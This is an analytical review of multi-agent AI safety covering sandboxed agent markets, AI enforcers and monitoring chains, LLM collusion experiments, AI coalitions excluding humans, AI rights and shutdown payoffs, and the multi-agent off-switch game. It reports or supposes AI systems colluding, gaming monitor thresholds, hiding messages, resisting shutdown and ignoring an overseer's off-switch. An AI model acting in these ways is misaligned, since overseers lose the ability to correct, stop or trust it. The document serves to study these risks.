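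In one of their examples, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. One gives way in return for a payment in a currency made for agents, which it can later spend on something its user wants more. A separate currency also partly insulates the agents' market from the wider economy, because regulators can control how agents exchange it for ordinary money. The insulation can't be complete, because agents in a fully sealed market couldn't book an actual room, and the market would be useless.

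A later paper from the same group, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), develops the sandbox into a safety plan. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, might first arise from many specialised agents working together, and that people might not recognise it immediately. The plan has four layers of defence: market design, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market design starts by separating agents from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents get outside data only through gateways that people have vetted. If an agent tries to run code, make a payment or send a message outside, a person checks the action before it takes effect.

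That last step is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, where Tomašev and colleagues say real-time human oversight "will often be impossible" because AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant. A person who needs a minute per action can check 480 in an eight-hour day, so either the market slows to that speed at its boundary or machines do most of the checking. Firms would also be tempted to let their agents skip human review, and no single firm or regulator controls how permeable the whole economy is.

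Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one layer to be enough, and rely on the layers failing for different reasons. A market rule and a law plausibly would. But if the same AI model tests agents before they enter the market and monitors them afterwards, one blind spot could let a dangerous agent past both checks.

### A public rulebook with automatic sanctions

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, take up DeepMind's proposal and concentrate on sanctions. They assume that capable agents may have goals of their own and may deceive people about them, so they put the rules outside the agents:

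1. Designers draw a "governance graph", which shows the standings an agent can have (such as active, warned, fined or suspended) and the permitted moves between them.
2. They publish a manifest, a file that gives each rule in a fixed form: who must or must not do what, under which conditions, and what happens otherwise.
3. A component called the Oracle watches public records of the agents' behaviour and opens a case when it finds evidence of an offence.
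4. A second component, the Controller, imposes the sanction that the manifest lists for that case and records it in a permanent log.
5. An agent that behaves well for long enough regains its active standing.

They also prove that if the sanction is larger than anything an agent could gain by deviating alone, the best outcome for the group becomes an equilibrium. The booking platform's fee works the same way. The proof assumes that the enforcer catches every offence.

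Their main argument for this approach is that it scales well. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, any of which might behave badly together, but designers only have to check one graph. The rules needn't grow with the number of agents, but whether the sanctions are large enough depends on what agents can gain, alone or as a group, and on how well they can hide it. Adding a more capable agent could therefore invalidate an earlier check.

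### The Cournot experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated Cournot markets, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. They built on a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, who found that language models running two firms divided the market, with each firm specialising in one of two products.

The numbers in that study show why. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity made of it. In the relevant case, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the firms had opposite advantages. In the competitive equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product and produces 60 units, the price rises from about 63 to 70, and each earns 1,800. Collusion therefore earns each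 firm about 356 more a round. If it led to a penalty a quarter of the time, the penalty would have to be at least 1,422 to offset that gain.

In the new experiment, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against the other two. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but they saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes. There were 90 runs without rules, 90 with a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and 90 under the governance graph.

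The Oracle was an ordinary program with fixed thresholds. It checked for firms that specialised too much, products that one firm dominated, and quantities that moved together or hardly differed between firms. The Controller first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and suspended the firm as a last resort. The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing specialisation and concentration with the competitive equilibrium.

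| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (grade 4) | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference on average, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it.

The Controller issued 427 fines, nearly five per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. These agents were therefore not deterred in the way the formula describes, since an agent that expects a large enough penalty never offends. The firms may have learned from the fines or followed instructions, because every round they received a notice with their standing and advice to "diversify across commodities". No group received these notices without the fines, so the results don't separate the two explanations.

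The Oracle also monitored measures much like those the researchers used to grade collusion. Firms could have learned to stay below its thresholds while keeping prices high, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds. Profits fell by 16%, but some of that drop may have come from fines rather than lower prices.

The experiment is still good evidence that enforced rules can work where a written ban doesn't. But enforcement was easy because the firms couldn't hide their output, refuse to pay or leave the market, and were instructed to care about profit.

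### The regress

A market with two firms needs only a simple program as its enforcer. For more complicated rules, there is an argument that enforcement can't replace alignment:

1. AI agents act too quickly and too often for people to check every action.
2. Machines must therefore do most of the enforcement, and wherever applying a rule takes judgement, those machines must be AI systems.
3. An AI enforcer will do its job only if it shares the designer's goals or has incentives to do it.
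4. Incentives work only if someone else checks the enforcer and can punish it, and that checker needs a reason to be honest too.

It follows that either some enforcer is aligned, or the chain of enforcers never ends.

The premise about speed is hard to dispute, although people can check a sample of actions. The step from machines to AI systems is weaker. The Cournot Oracle had no goals, so it couldn't be bribed. A simple program without goals can also count bookings, limit spending or block a connection, as long as nobody tampers with it. But no simple program can reliably tell whether code is malware or whether a research plan is dangerous, and those judgements matter most for safety.

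AI systems that supervise others already have trouble getting the information they need. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that each agent reads material its supervisor never sees and may reveal only some of its reasoning. Because this makes offences harder to find, the supervisor also needs an incentive to put in the extra effort.

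*Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson, 2009) uses a rule from Gary Becker and George Stigler for how much an official must stand to lose to be deterred from abusing power. The amount is at least the profit from the abuse divided by the chance of discovery. If an enforcer could take a bribe of 1,000 credits with a 10% chance of discovery, it must have at least 10,000 credits at stake. Somebody then has to decide whether the enforcer loses the 10,000, and the enforcer would pay that person a lot for a favorable decision.

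*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies a chain in which each monitor investigates the one before. A monitor that finds wrongdoing can report it or take a bribe to stay silent. The wrongdoer would pay up to the size of the punishment, so the reward for reporting must be at least as large. But that reward also tempts the monitor to invent offences, so the punishment for false accusations must be larger than the reward, because the next monitor will miss some lies.

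For example, suppose every monitor investigates and catches 80% of lies. If the original offence carries a punishment of 100, the first monitor's reward must be at least 100, and the punishment for a false accusation at least 125. The next monitor's reward must then be at least 125, and the punishment for its lies at least 156. By the tenth monitor the minimum punishment is about 930, and by the thirtieth it is about 81,000.

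Strulovici proves that if rewards have any upper limit and monitors can miss a lie, rules that prevent bribery can't also produce honest investigations. A monitor has no reason to be honest if the next one won't investigate honestly, so the failure spreads back to the first monitor. Adding more selfish monitors doesn't solve the problem. Strulovici concludes that institutions depend heavily on ethical behaviour, which for AI monitors would mean being aligned.

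### Hurwicz's circle of guards

Hurwicz, the economist who defined mechanisms, also considered this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He argues that a Nash equilibrium does not enforce itself. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by switching to another *legal* move, but the "true game" also includes illegal moves, and somebody may gain by making one.

Hurwicz thinks Juvenal was too pessimistic, and one of his answers is that the chain of guards can form a circle. Guard 1 looks after a treasure, guard 2 checks on guard 1, guard 3 checks on guard 2, and guard 1 checks on guard 3, so three guards are enough. He says this works if watching "implies being successful in creating truthful behavior". The circle removes the need for infinitely many guards, but it leaves open why any of them would be honest.

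Suppose the treasure is worth 300, and a guard who reports an offence receives 50. Guard 1 can take the treasure, pay 60 to guard 2 to ignore the theft and 60 to guard 3 to ignore guard 2's silence, and keep 180. A reward above 150 would make these bribes too expensive. But it would also give guard 2 a reason to falsely report a theft, and guard 3 won't always notice the lie. The designer could instead vary the rewards and keep them secret, so guard 1 doesn't know how much to offer. But if the guards are three copies of one AI model, they may not need bribes to act together.

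Strulovici adds that the guards in a circle have indirect power over those who watch them. Guard 1 can threaten to report guard 3 unless guard 3 makes trouble for guard 2. His theorem is about chains in which every monitor is new, so it doesn't show that all circles fail. But Hurwicz's circle fails under collusion unless it has further safeguards.

Myerson proposes a sturdier arrangement, in which the guards judge one another as a group and all hear the evidence against any member. If they convict someone unfairly, they stop trusting one another and risk losing the privileges they share, so each has a reason to judge fairly. This may well hold a group together, but Myerson is describing how a ruling faction stays in power. Having a reason to treat one another fairly does not by itself give the members a reason to protect anyone outside the group.

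Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for its own monitoring. A designer can do something similar by planting offences and paying the monitor for each one it finds. Testing AI monitors this way would take few resources. The method works as long as the monitor can't tell planted offences from real ones and nobody gives it a list of the planted ones.

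Hurwicz's other answers depend on people. Some guardians, whom he calls "intervenors", are honest because of their own ethical standards. An AI intervenor of this kind would again be an aligned system. Voters can also be the final guardians, by removing corrupt officials. This ends the chain of guardians without an aligned AI system, provided people can tell when their enforcers have failed.

Suppose AI enforcers decide a million cases a day, and people recheck 100 of them at random. If the enforcers corrupt 1% of their decisions, people have a 63% chance of finding at least one bad decision on the first day. If they corrupt a single decision, the chance of finding it is 1 in 10,000, and the penalty would have to be 10,000 times the gain to deter them. Random checks by people therefore work well against routine corruption but poorly against a single decision that allows a catastrophe.

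In *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* (2020), Strulovici finds that whether people can learn the facts from unethical investigators depends on how much evidence is available. He contrasts scientific results, which others can reproduce, with the evidence from a crime. AI enforcement may have an advantage because investigators can rerun an agent many times if its developer has saved a copy of it and a full record of its situation. No court can do this with a human suspect, but the advantage disappears if the enforcers can edit the record.

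### Enforcers weaker than the agents they police

Enforcement can work even when the enforcers are less capable than the agents. Auditors regularly check traders who know the markets better than the auditors do. An enforcer can decide which actions the agents can take, record everything and ask for a second opinion, and checking work is often easier than doing it. In the peer-prediction experiments by Qiu and colleagues, small models could often distinguish between honest and deceptive answers from models many times their size.

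The opposing view is that capability affects every part of the deterrence condition. Pierucci and colleagues themselves write that more capable agents can learn to deceive less powerful models. If the chance of detection falls from 50% to 0.5% as agents improve, the penalty has to be 100 times larger to deter the same offence. Better agents may also find more profitable offences and more ways to escape. Debate might help a weak enforcer, but in tests by Elasky and colleagues it helped weak judges only above a certain level of ability.

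Both views can be right about different rules. A weak enforcer can hold a strong agent to a spending limit if the agent has no other way to spend. It will have much more trouble deciding whether a design it doesn't understand contains a hidden flaw. The Cournot experiment is of little help in judging the harder case, because its evidence was a few public numbers.

In another of Myerson's models, an agent becomes strong enough to defy its enforcer. A ruler appoints a governor who can govern well, take bribes or rebel. Suppose bribery brings the governor 10 credits a month but raises the average number of crises from 0.1 to 0.3 a month. The ruler sees only the crises, so to deter bribery, each crisis must reduce the governor's future rewards by 10/(0.3 − 0.1) = 50 credits. If a rebellion would be worth 1,000 credits to her, her expected future rewards must always be at least 1,050, because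 otherwise losing 50 would give her a reason to rebel.

An AI agent that could seize something worth a million credits would need more than a million credits in future rewards to keep obeying the rules. It would also have to trust the designer to pay.

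## Whether agreements among AI systems would include humans

An AI agent that nobody is strong enough to punish may still keep an agreement if it gains more by keeping the agreement than by breaking it. People's safety would then depend on which agreements powerful AI systems choose to make and whether people are parties to them. Cooperative game theory, which studies binding agreements, can help answer both questions.

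### What each party can demand

A coalition is a group of parties that make such an agreement. Its value, written v(S) for a coalition S, is the total its members can secure without help from anyone else. Suppose humanity (H) bargains with two AI systems, A and B, and the coalitions have the following values in credits.

| Coalition | Value |
|---|---|
| H alone | 1 |
| A alone, or B alone | 4 |
| H with A, or H with B | 6 |
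| A with B | 12 |
| All three | 14 |

The parties do best together, so they have 14 credits to divide. A division is in the core if no coalition could get more for its members by leaving. H must get at least 1, because it could get that much alone. A and B must together get at least 12, because they could get that much without H, which leaves at most 2 for H. So H gets between 1 and 2 in any core division. If H held out for 3, A and B would have only 11 and would do better to leave together.

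The core can also be empty. Suppose that any two of three parties can take a whole pot of 12 credits. In a stable division, each of the three pairs would need at least 12. These requirements add up to 36 and count each party's share twice, so the pot would have to contain at least 18. With only 12, no division is stable. If two parties agree on 6 each, the third can offer one of them 7 and keep 5, and the party left out can then make a better offer, and so on. This gives a weak party some hope, since no agreement shuts it out for good, but not much if the first pair to form can destroy it before it makes its offer.

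The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, always gives a single answer. Imagine that the parties join one at a time and each receives whatever its arrival adds to the group's value. A party's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all possible orders of arrival. For party i among n parties, it is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

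where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain i (including the empty group, whose value is 0), and |S| is the number of parties in S. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Three parties can arrive in six orders. H adds 1 in the two orders where it arrives first, and 2 in the other four, so its Shapley value is (1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/6, or about 1.67. Each AI system gets about 6.17. Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions that many people find fair: it divides the whole total, treats interchangeable parties alike, gives nothing to a party that never adds anything, and gives consistent results when two games are added together.

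Now suppose H gets nothing alone and adds nothing to any coalition, so all three parties together get the same 12 credits that A and B get without H. H's Shapley value is 0. Its share in the core is also 0, because A and B can demand the full 12.

Both solutions give more to parties with more bargaining power, which comes from what a party could get elsewhere and what the others would lose without it. Neither depends on what a party needs. A division that leaves people to starve can be stable, and it can also be fair by Shapley's conditions.

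Bargaining power also depends on force. Suppose A and B could seize everything H contributes, at a cost of c credits, and H couldn't stop them. They could then get 14 − c without H's consent, so no division in the core would give H more than c. If the seizure cost them 0.1 credits, H would get at most 0.1, however much H contributed.

### The argument that AI systems would leave people out

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, imagines 20 superintelligent systems with different goals, plus humanity. He thinks the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is that the 20 cooperate with each other and not with people. He makes the argument in one sentence of a long list, so some of its premises are implicit. In full, it goes roughly like this:

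1. There will be several AI systems far more capable than people, and none of them will care about people.
2. These systems will be able to make agreements that each of them can trust.
3. People can't take part in agreements of this kind.
4. The systems will gain more by dividing the world among themselves than by giving people a share.

Once AI systems had enough power between them, they could write new laws that covered only themselves. They could do this even if they had become powerful gradually, in an economy whose laws they already obeyed, though some people hope those laws would go on protecting everyone. It would help more if even one of the 20 systems cared about people, because it could bargain for them, and a twentieth of what 20 superintelligences could produce might be plenty for humanity. But someone would first have to align that system, at least in part.

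The systems must also be able to trust one another. Yudkowsky expects them to do so by reasoning about each other's code, much as the programs in Tennenholtz's games do, but he also describes a simpler method. Suppose people ask one AI system to design a machine and another to check the design. The designer could include hidden code for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two systems, and the checker would see this and approve the design.

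This works only if the checker can tell from the code what goals the new system will have. People can't do that for the systems they build today, so the AI systems would first have to solve a problem much like alignment. If that problem is hard even for them, their agreements will be less reliable than Yudkowsky assumes.

He thinks people can't take part because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they couldn't tell whether it would keep its word. But people often make deals with others whose minds they can't read. *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who want to exchange their work on a project. Each has a software assistant that releases its owner's part when the other part arrives, and Alice and Bob can both read the two programs beforehand. A person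 and an AI system could trade in the same way. Such programs work well for small exchanges, but the guarantee people need most is that a superintelligence will never try to take over, and no simple program can provide it.

The remaining premise is that AI systems benefit from leaving people out. In the three-party example, this is false unless force is used, because A and B get 12 without H and between 12 and 13 with H. They gain by excluding people only if taking what people have, or replacing what people do, would use up less than the share they would otherwise give people.

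*Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes a social contract between people and AI systems, points to another possible drawback of excluding people. AI systems would benefit from such a contract partly because it would protect them from each other. If system A helps system B rob people, A learns that B will rob a weaker party, and A may one day be weaker than B. AI systems could try to avoid this problem by agreeing to protect only parties above a certain level of ability. That would be easy if they were all about equally strong and far stronger than people, but if their abilities varied widely, the weakest systems would have reason to fear that the others would later raise the threshold.

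### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people could live peacefully with misaligned AI systems by giving them legal rights. They consider systems that can plan strategically and whose goals conflict with people's. These systems are moderately powerful, meaning they might win a conflict with humanity but can't be sure of it.

Under current law, a company owns its AI systems and can do what it likes with them. A system that shares 40% of the company's goals is worth less to it than one that shares 80%, so the company will want to retrain or replace the first system. The system can predict this and has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein use "attack" for any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, including an attempt by humans to shut an AI system down. Their payoff table lists the humans' payoff first.

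| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening the AI system with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

A right not to be shut down might not help either. Suppose such a right forces people to give an obedient AI system some of the 5,000 credits they would get by attacking it. The system will obey only if it gets more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting back. People will prefer this arrangement only if they keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the system alone. Any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 meets both conditions. But if a one-sided attack brought 3,999 credits instead of 5,000, no transfer would meet both. People also give something up under the right,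 so the AI system has reason to expect they will eventually withdraw it.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts could enforce small contracts, such as one that exchanges computing time for a vaccine design, but not a contract against attacking, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. In the model, each trade earns each side 3 credits, so after 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could have got from a surprise attack.

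This calculation gives a credit in the distant future the same weight as a credit today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would in general just increase the number of trades needed, but if the discounting is steep enough, no number of trades is enough. If a credit in the next round has a weight of δ relative to one now, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, so attacking is better. With one trade a day, a weight of 0.9994 means valuing next year's credits at about 80% of today's. The weight also has to allow for the chance that trade will stop, for example because people have nothing left to sell.

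The model also gives an attacker a total of 5,000 credits no matter when it attacks, so the attacker loses everything it earned from trade. A real attacker might keep those earnings and take the other side's as well. Past trade would then not in itself protect either side, because only future trade would give them a reason for peace.

Even if future trade is worth more than an attack, peace isn't certain. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their solution turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual attack is still an equilibrium. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, it is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is at least 50% likely to choose it too. If trade is worth 14,000, 10% is enough. They therefore want people to grant the rights before AI systems become dangerous. People would then be giving up profits they could have kept, which would be a credible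 sign that they intended to cooperate.

Some evidence from human history suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less conflict today between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups have long traded. But neither group could replace the other's workers with copies of its own, as AI systems might be able to do with human workers.

A more serious problem is that the model treats all AI systems as a single player, which loses its only trading partner if it destroys humanity. Salib and Goldstein defend this choice by saying that the first such system might have millions of copies that have the same goals and would act as one. But if there are several independent systems, one that attacks people can keep trading with the others. If 99% of its gains come from trade with other AI systems, trade with people earns it 0.03 credits a round instead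 of 3, and earning 5,000 from people would take about 167,000 rounds. Each system would therefore lose very little by agreeing with the others to exclude people.

### Comparative advantage and its limits

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade will keep the peace only as long as people have something worth buying. They think people could still have something worth buying long after AI systems are better than them at everything, because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less by doing it than others would.

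In their example, a lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer is better at tax returns, but she still hires the accountant, because half an hour of her time is worth $500.

An AI system could hire people for the same reason. Suppose it values an hour of chip time at 1,000 credits, and a robot would need an hour of chip time to repair a server. A person would take all day and charge 300 credits. The system gains 700 credits by hiring the person, even though the robot is faster. If it finds more valuable uses for its chips, it will have more reason to hire people.

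This works only if the AI system is short of something that people don't need. People can live without AI chips, but not without energy or land. Comparative advantage can make trade better than no trade, but it doesn't make trade better than theft. Suppose the system could earn 1,200 credits a day from the energy and land that support the worker. It would then gain more by taking them than by hiring the worker, which earns it 700 a day. Salib and Goldstein say that a system short of energy would have a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark".

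It doesn't guarantee a living wage either. If chips became so plentiful that an extra hour cost 20 credits, the AI system would pay no more than 20 for the repair, even if a person needed 50 a day to live. Salib and Goldstein hope that powerful systems would solve an energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and would then be short of chips. That could happen, but a system that can build fusion reactors can probably build chip factories too.

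If people's work loses its value, AI systems' only remaining reason for peace is the destruction a conflict would cause. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the resources from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more. But if the AI side had a 99% chance of winning, it could expect about 79%, so it would prefer peace only if people kept less than about 21%. If its weapons also destroyed only 1% of resources instead of 20%, that limit would fall to about 2%.

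To deter AI systems from conflict with people, Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch that works at least some of the time, or a system that would cripple advanced chip production if people were losing. They would also forbid AI systems to buy weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would deny them a right to copy themselves. People would need a way to enforce these rules.

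*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) discusses the worry that giving AI systems legal rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous one. It replies that human rights often conflict, and that the law could balance people's rights against those of AI systems in a similar way. That may answer the legal worry, but an AI system has less reason to trust people who can lawfully switch it off, and cooperation in a stag hunt depends heavily on trust.

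Rights could also make a later conflict worse, because an AI system could use its earnings to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein reply that, for the systems they have in mind, conflict is almost certain without rights, so rights can only delay or prevent it. They concede that people might have some chance in the earlier conflict and none in the later one. Their reply also depends on the payoffs in their first table. If people could have kept a system under control without giving it rights, letting it build wealth might create the danger that the rights were meant to prevent.

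### Many powers that check each other

The Foresight Institute also relies on voluntary exchange, but among many AI systems rather than between people and a single AI system. It compares this to the United States Constitution, which sets institutions against each other so that none can become a tyrant. On this view, people don't have to worry about what AI systems want, as long as the systems can get it only through voluntary cooperation.

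This would remove the need to find out the systems' goals, but only if nobody can use force successfully. The Foresight Institute therefore wants much better computer security and physical defences in which many parties watch one another. It also wants every party to remain much smaller than the rest of the world combined.

A limit on the size of single parties isn't enough, because coalitions can be much stronger than their members. In the three-party example, A and B can each get only 4 of the 14 credits alone, but 12 together. Twenty AI systems could each have less than 5% of the world's resources and together have almost all of them. The Foresight Institute itself warns that AI agents might cooperate better than people because they can make more binding commitments.

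People might not notice such a coalition forming. The Foresight Institute describes an experiment in which a model had bad inside news about Microsoft that it wasn't allowed to reveal. When asked for investment advice, it talked about clouds on the horizon, and another model understood the hint.

Even without a conspiracy, competition can lead to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the rise of agriculture as an example. Early farmers were less well fed and less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land. Farmers therefore tended to win fights over territory, and hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die.

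Competition with AI systems could displace people without any fighting. Suppose people and AI systems each start with half of all wealth, and people's wealth grows by 3% a year while the AI systems' wealth grows by 30%. After 20 years, people are 80% richer but own only about 1% of the total. They may be very comfortable if goods are cheap. But if AI systems want the same land and energy, they can outbid people for both through voluntary sales.

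Assadi considers three things that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or defences so good that a community can safely ignore its competitors. Strong defences would help people most directly, because people who can keep their land and power supply don't have to be useful to anyone. In the three-party example, they would raise what H can get alone, which is the least it can receive in the core.

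The Foresight Institute would also rather strengthen people than weaken AI systems, and it expects AI assistants to find partners and negotiate for their users. Such an assistant could give people some of the bargaining power they lack, but only if it stays loyal to its user when other AI systems offer it a better deal.

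## Whether aligned agents make a safe group

An assistant can act only in its user's interest and still leave that user worse off. In the booking game, each assistant tried only to get a good dinner for its own user, and each user ended up with 1 point instead of 3. Good rules might therefore be necessary even if every developer solved alignment, because each system would be aligned with its own principal, and principals want different things.

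### Delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study this situation in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, each person, or principal, has one agent, and only the agents can act. Each outcome has one set of payoffs for the agents and another for the principals.

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beach road. A car gets a payoff of 6 for taking the autobahn and 2 for taking the beach road. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or by 2 on the beach road.

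| | Second takes autobahn | Second takes beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **First takes autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First takes beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If one had taken the beach road, their total would have been 8 instead of 6. The passengers therefore lose 2 points between them, even if their payoffs exactly match their cars'.

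Sourbut and colleagues separate failures of control, where an agent doesn't do what its principal wants, from failures of cooperation, where agents don't work well together. Either kind of failure can come from the agents' preferences or from their abilities, so they define four measures, each ranging from 0 to 1.

| | For each agent | For the group |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment** | How similar the agent's preferences are to its principal's | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another's |
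| **Capability** | How close the agent comes to its best reply to what the others do | How far the group gets from its worst equilibrium towards the highest possible welfare |

The researchers first put all payoffs on a common scale, since multiplying someone's payoffs by 10 doesn't change what they prefer. An agent scores 1 for alignment if it has its principal's preferences and 0 if it has the opposite ones. The group's alignment depends on how far each agent's preferences are from those of an imaginary agent that wants the highest total payoff. The two cars score about 0.35 for group alignment under the distance measure used in the paper's experiments. Their group capability is 0 if both take the autobahn and 1 if their payoffs total 8.

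The four measures are independent in the sense that any three can stay fixed while the fourth takes any value in some game. This result only shows what is possible, and in practice the same training might well improve several measures at once. But a high score on one doesn't imply high scores on the others.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and rational agents can lose almost everything at stake in a game's only equilibrium, even if they want nearly the same thing. This happens in the price-naming game from Tewolde and colleagues' experiments if prices can go up to $100 instead of $5. Both agents want a high price, and the $2 bonus for naming the lower one is small next to $100. But each agent gains by naming a dollar less than the other, whatever price above $2 the other names, so in the only equilibrium both name $2.

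The main theorem limits how much the principals can lose. For rational agents whose payoffs are on the same scale as their principals', the average loss per principal is at most

(4K/n) × Σ mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + (1 − CC) × (w\* − w₀).

Here n is the number of principals, IAᵢ is agent i's alignment with its principal, mᵢ is how strongly that principal cares about the outcome, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures distance. CC is the group's capability, w\* is the agents' highest possible average payoff, and w₀ is their average payoff in the worst equilibrium. The full version adds terms for irrational agents and differences in scale.

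With aligned cars, the first part is 0 and the second is (1 − 0) × (4 − 3) = 1, which is the passengers' exact average loss. Suppose the first passenger in fact prefers the beach road. She would get 6 there alone and 3 in traffic, compared with 2 and 0 on the autobahn. With both cars on the autobahn, the passengers get 0 and 3, although they could have had 6 each. Their average loss is 4.5, the largest possible in this game, but the bound is more than 7. In this example, the theorem therefore gives the exact loss from failed cooperation, but its bound is too loose to be useful for measuring the loss from misalignment.

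Perfect scores don't guarantee the best outcome for people either. Suppose the second passenger is on her way to hospital, and every payoff matters ten times as much to her. Her car has the same preferences as she does, so it is perfectly aligned, but its payoffs are still 6 and 2. The two cars reach their best total of 8 whichever of them gets the autobahn. The passengers' total is 62 if she gets it and 26 if she doesn't. Sourbut and colleagues call the missing property calibration. Somebody has to decide how much weight each person's interests get, and aligning each agent with one person doesn't settle that.

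In simulations of small random games, principals did better as each of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability because coordination is easy when there are only about ten outcomes. Alignment was also easier to estimate than capability from limited data, but the data included the agents' payoffs, which nobody can observe directly in a language model.

### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

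The cars had different goals. A group can also fail when all its members want the same thing, and people may then lose the ability to step in.

A system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied corrigibility with the off-switch game, in which an agent can act, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. The agent doesn't know whether its action would help or harm the human. If the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, because the human will approve a helpful action and stop a harmful one.

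A human who makes mistakes might stop a helpful action, so a confident agent may prefer to go ahead. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out how confident it has to be. If the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β),

where β measures how error-prone the human is. At β = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time, and an agent with σ = 1 waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5.

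They then add a second agent. A firm is considering two advertising campaigns, and each agent handles one, which it can launch, ask the marketing manager about, or scrap. Launching without asking overrides the manager's off-switch. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of what the first would have earned alone plus 60% of what the second would have earned alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with σ = 1 and β = 1. The table shows what each agent expects, with the first agent's figure first.

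| | Second launches | Second waits | Second scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent scraps its campaign, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), so each is corrigible by itself. But if the second agent waits, the first prefers launching (0.41) to waiting (0.39), because the manager might run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. Once the first agent launches, the second does better by launching too, and then neither gains by going back to waiting. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both agents ignore the manager.

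In this example, the agents and the firm all receive the same real payoff, and none of them has bad goals. The agents disagree only about which campaign is good.

The problem doesn't depend on the example's narrow margin of 0.01. By the paper's formulas, both agents launching is an equilibrium whenever each values its own campaign at more than 0.3 and the other's at the negative of that amount, while an agent acting alone would wait at any value up to 0.5. A better manager would help. If β fell to 0.4, the manager would approve an action worth 1 about 92% of the time, and both launching would no longer be an equilibrium at 0.48.

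Corrigibility carries over to the group when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, because one agent's choice has no effect on what the other gains by waiting. Agrawal and colleagues call this a knife-edge case. For example, an agent that values its action at 0.4 will wait. But if the two actions together are worth an extra 0.15, the agent will value its action at 0.55 when the other agent acts, and will go ahead.

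An earlier version by Agrawal and colleagues has a simpler example, in which two countries' AI systems detect the same cyberthreat. If both wait for their governments, each gets a payoff of 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. A system that waits while the other acts gets 2, so if either expects the other to act, it will act too. Both waiting is also an equilibrium here, and an agreement between the governments might be enough to secure it.

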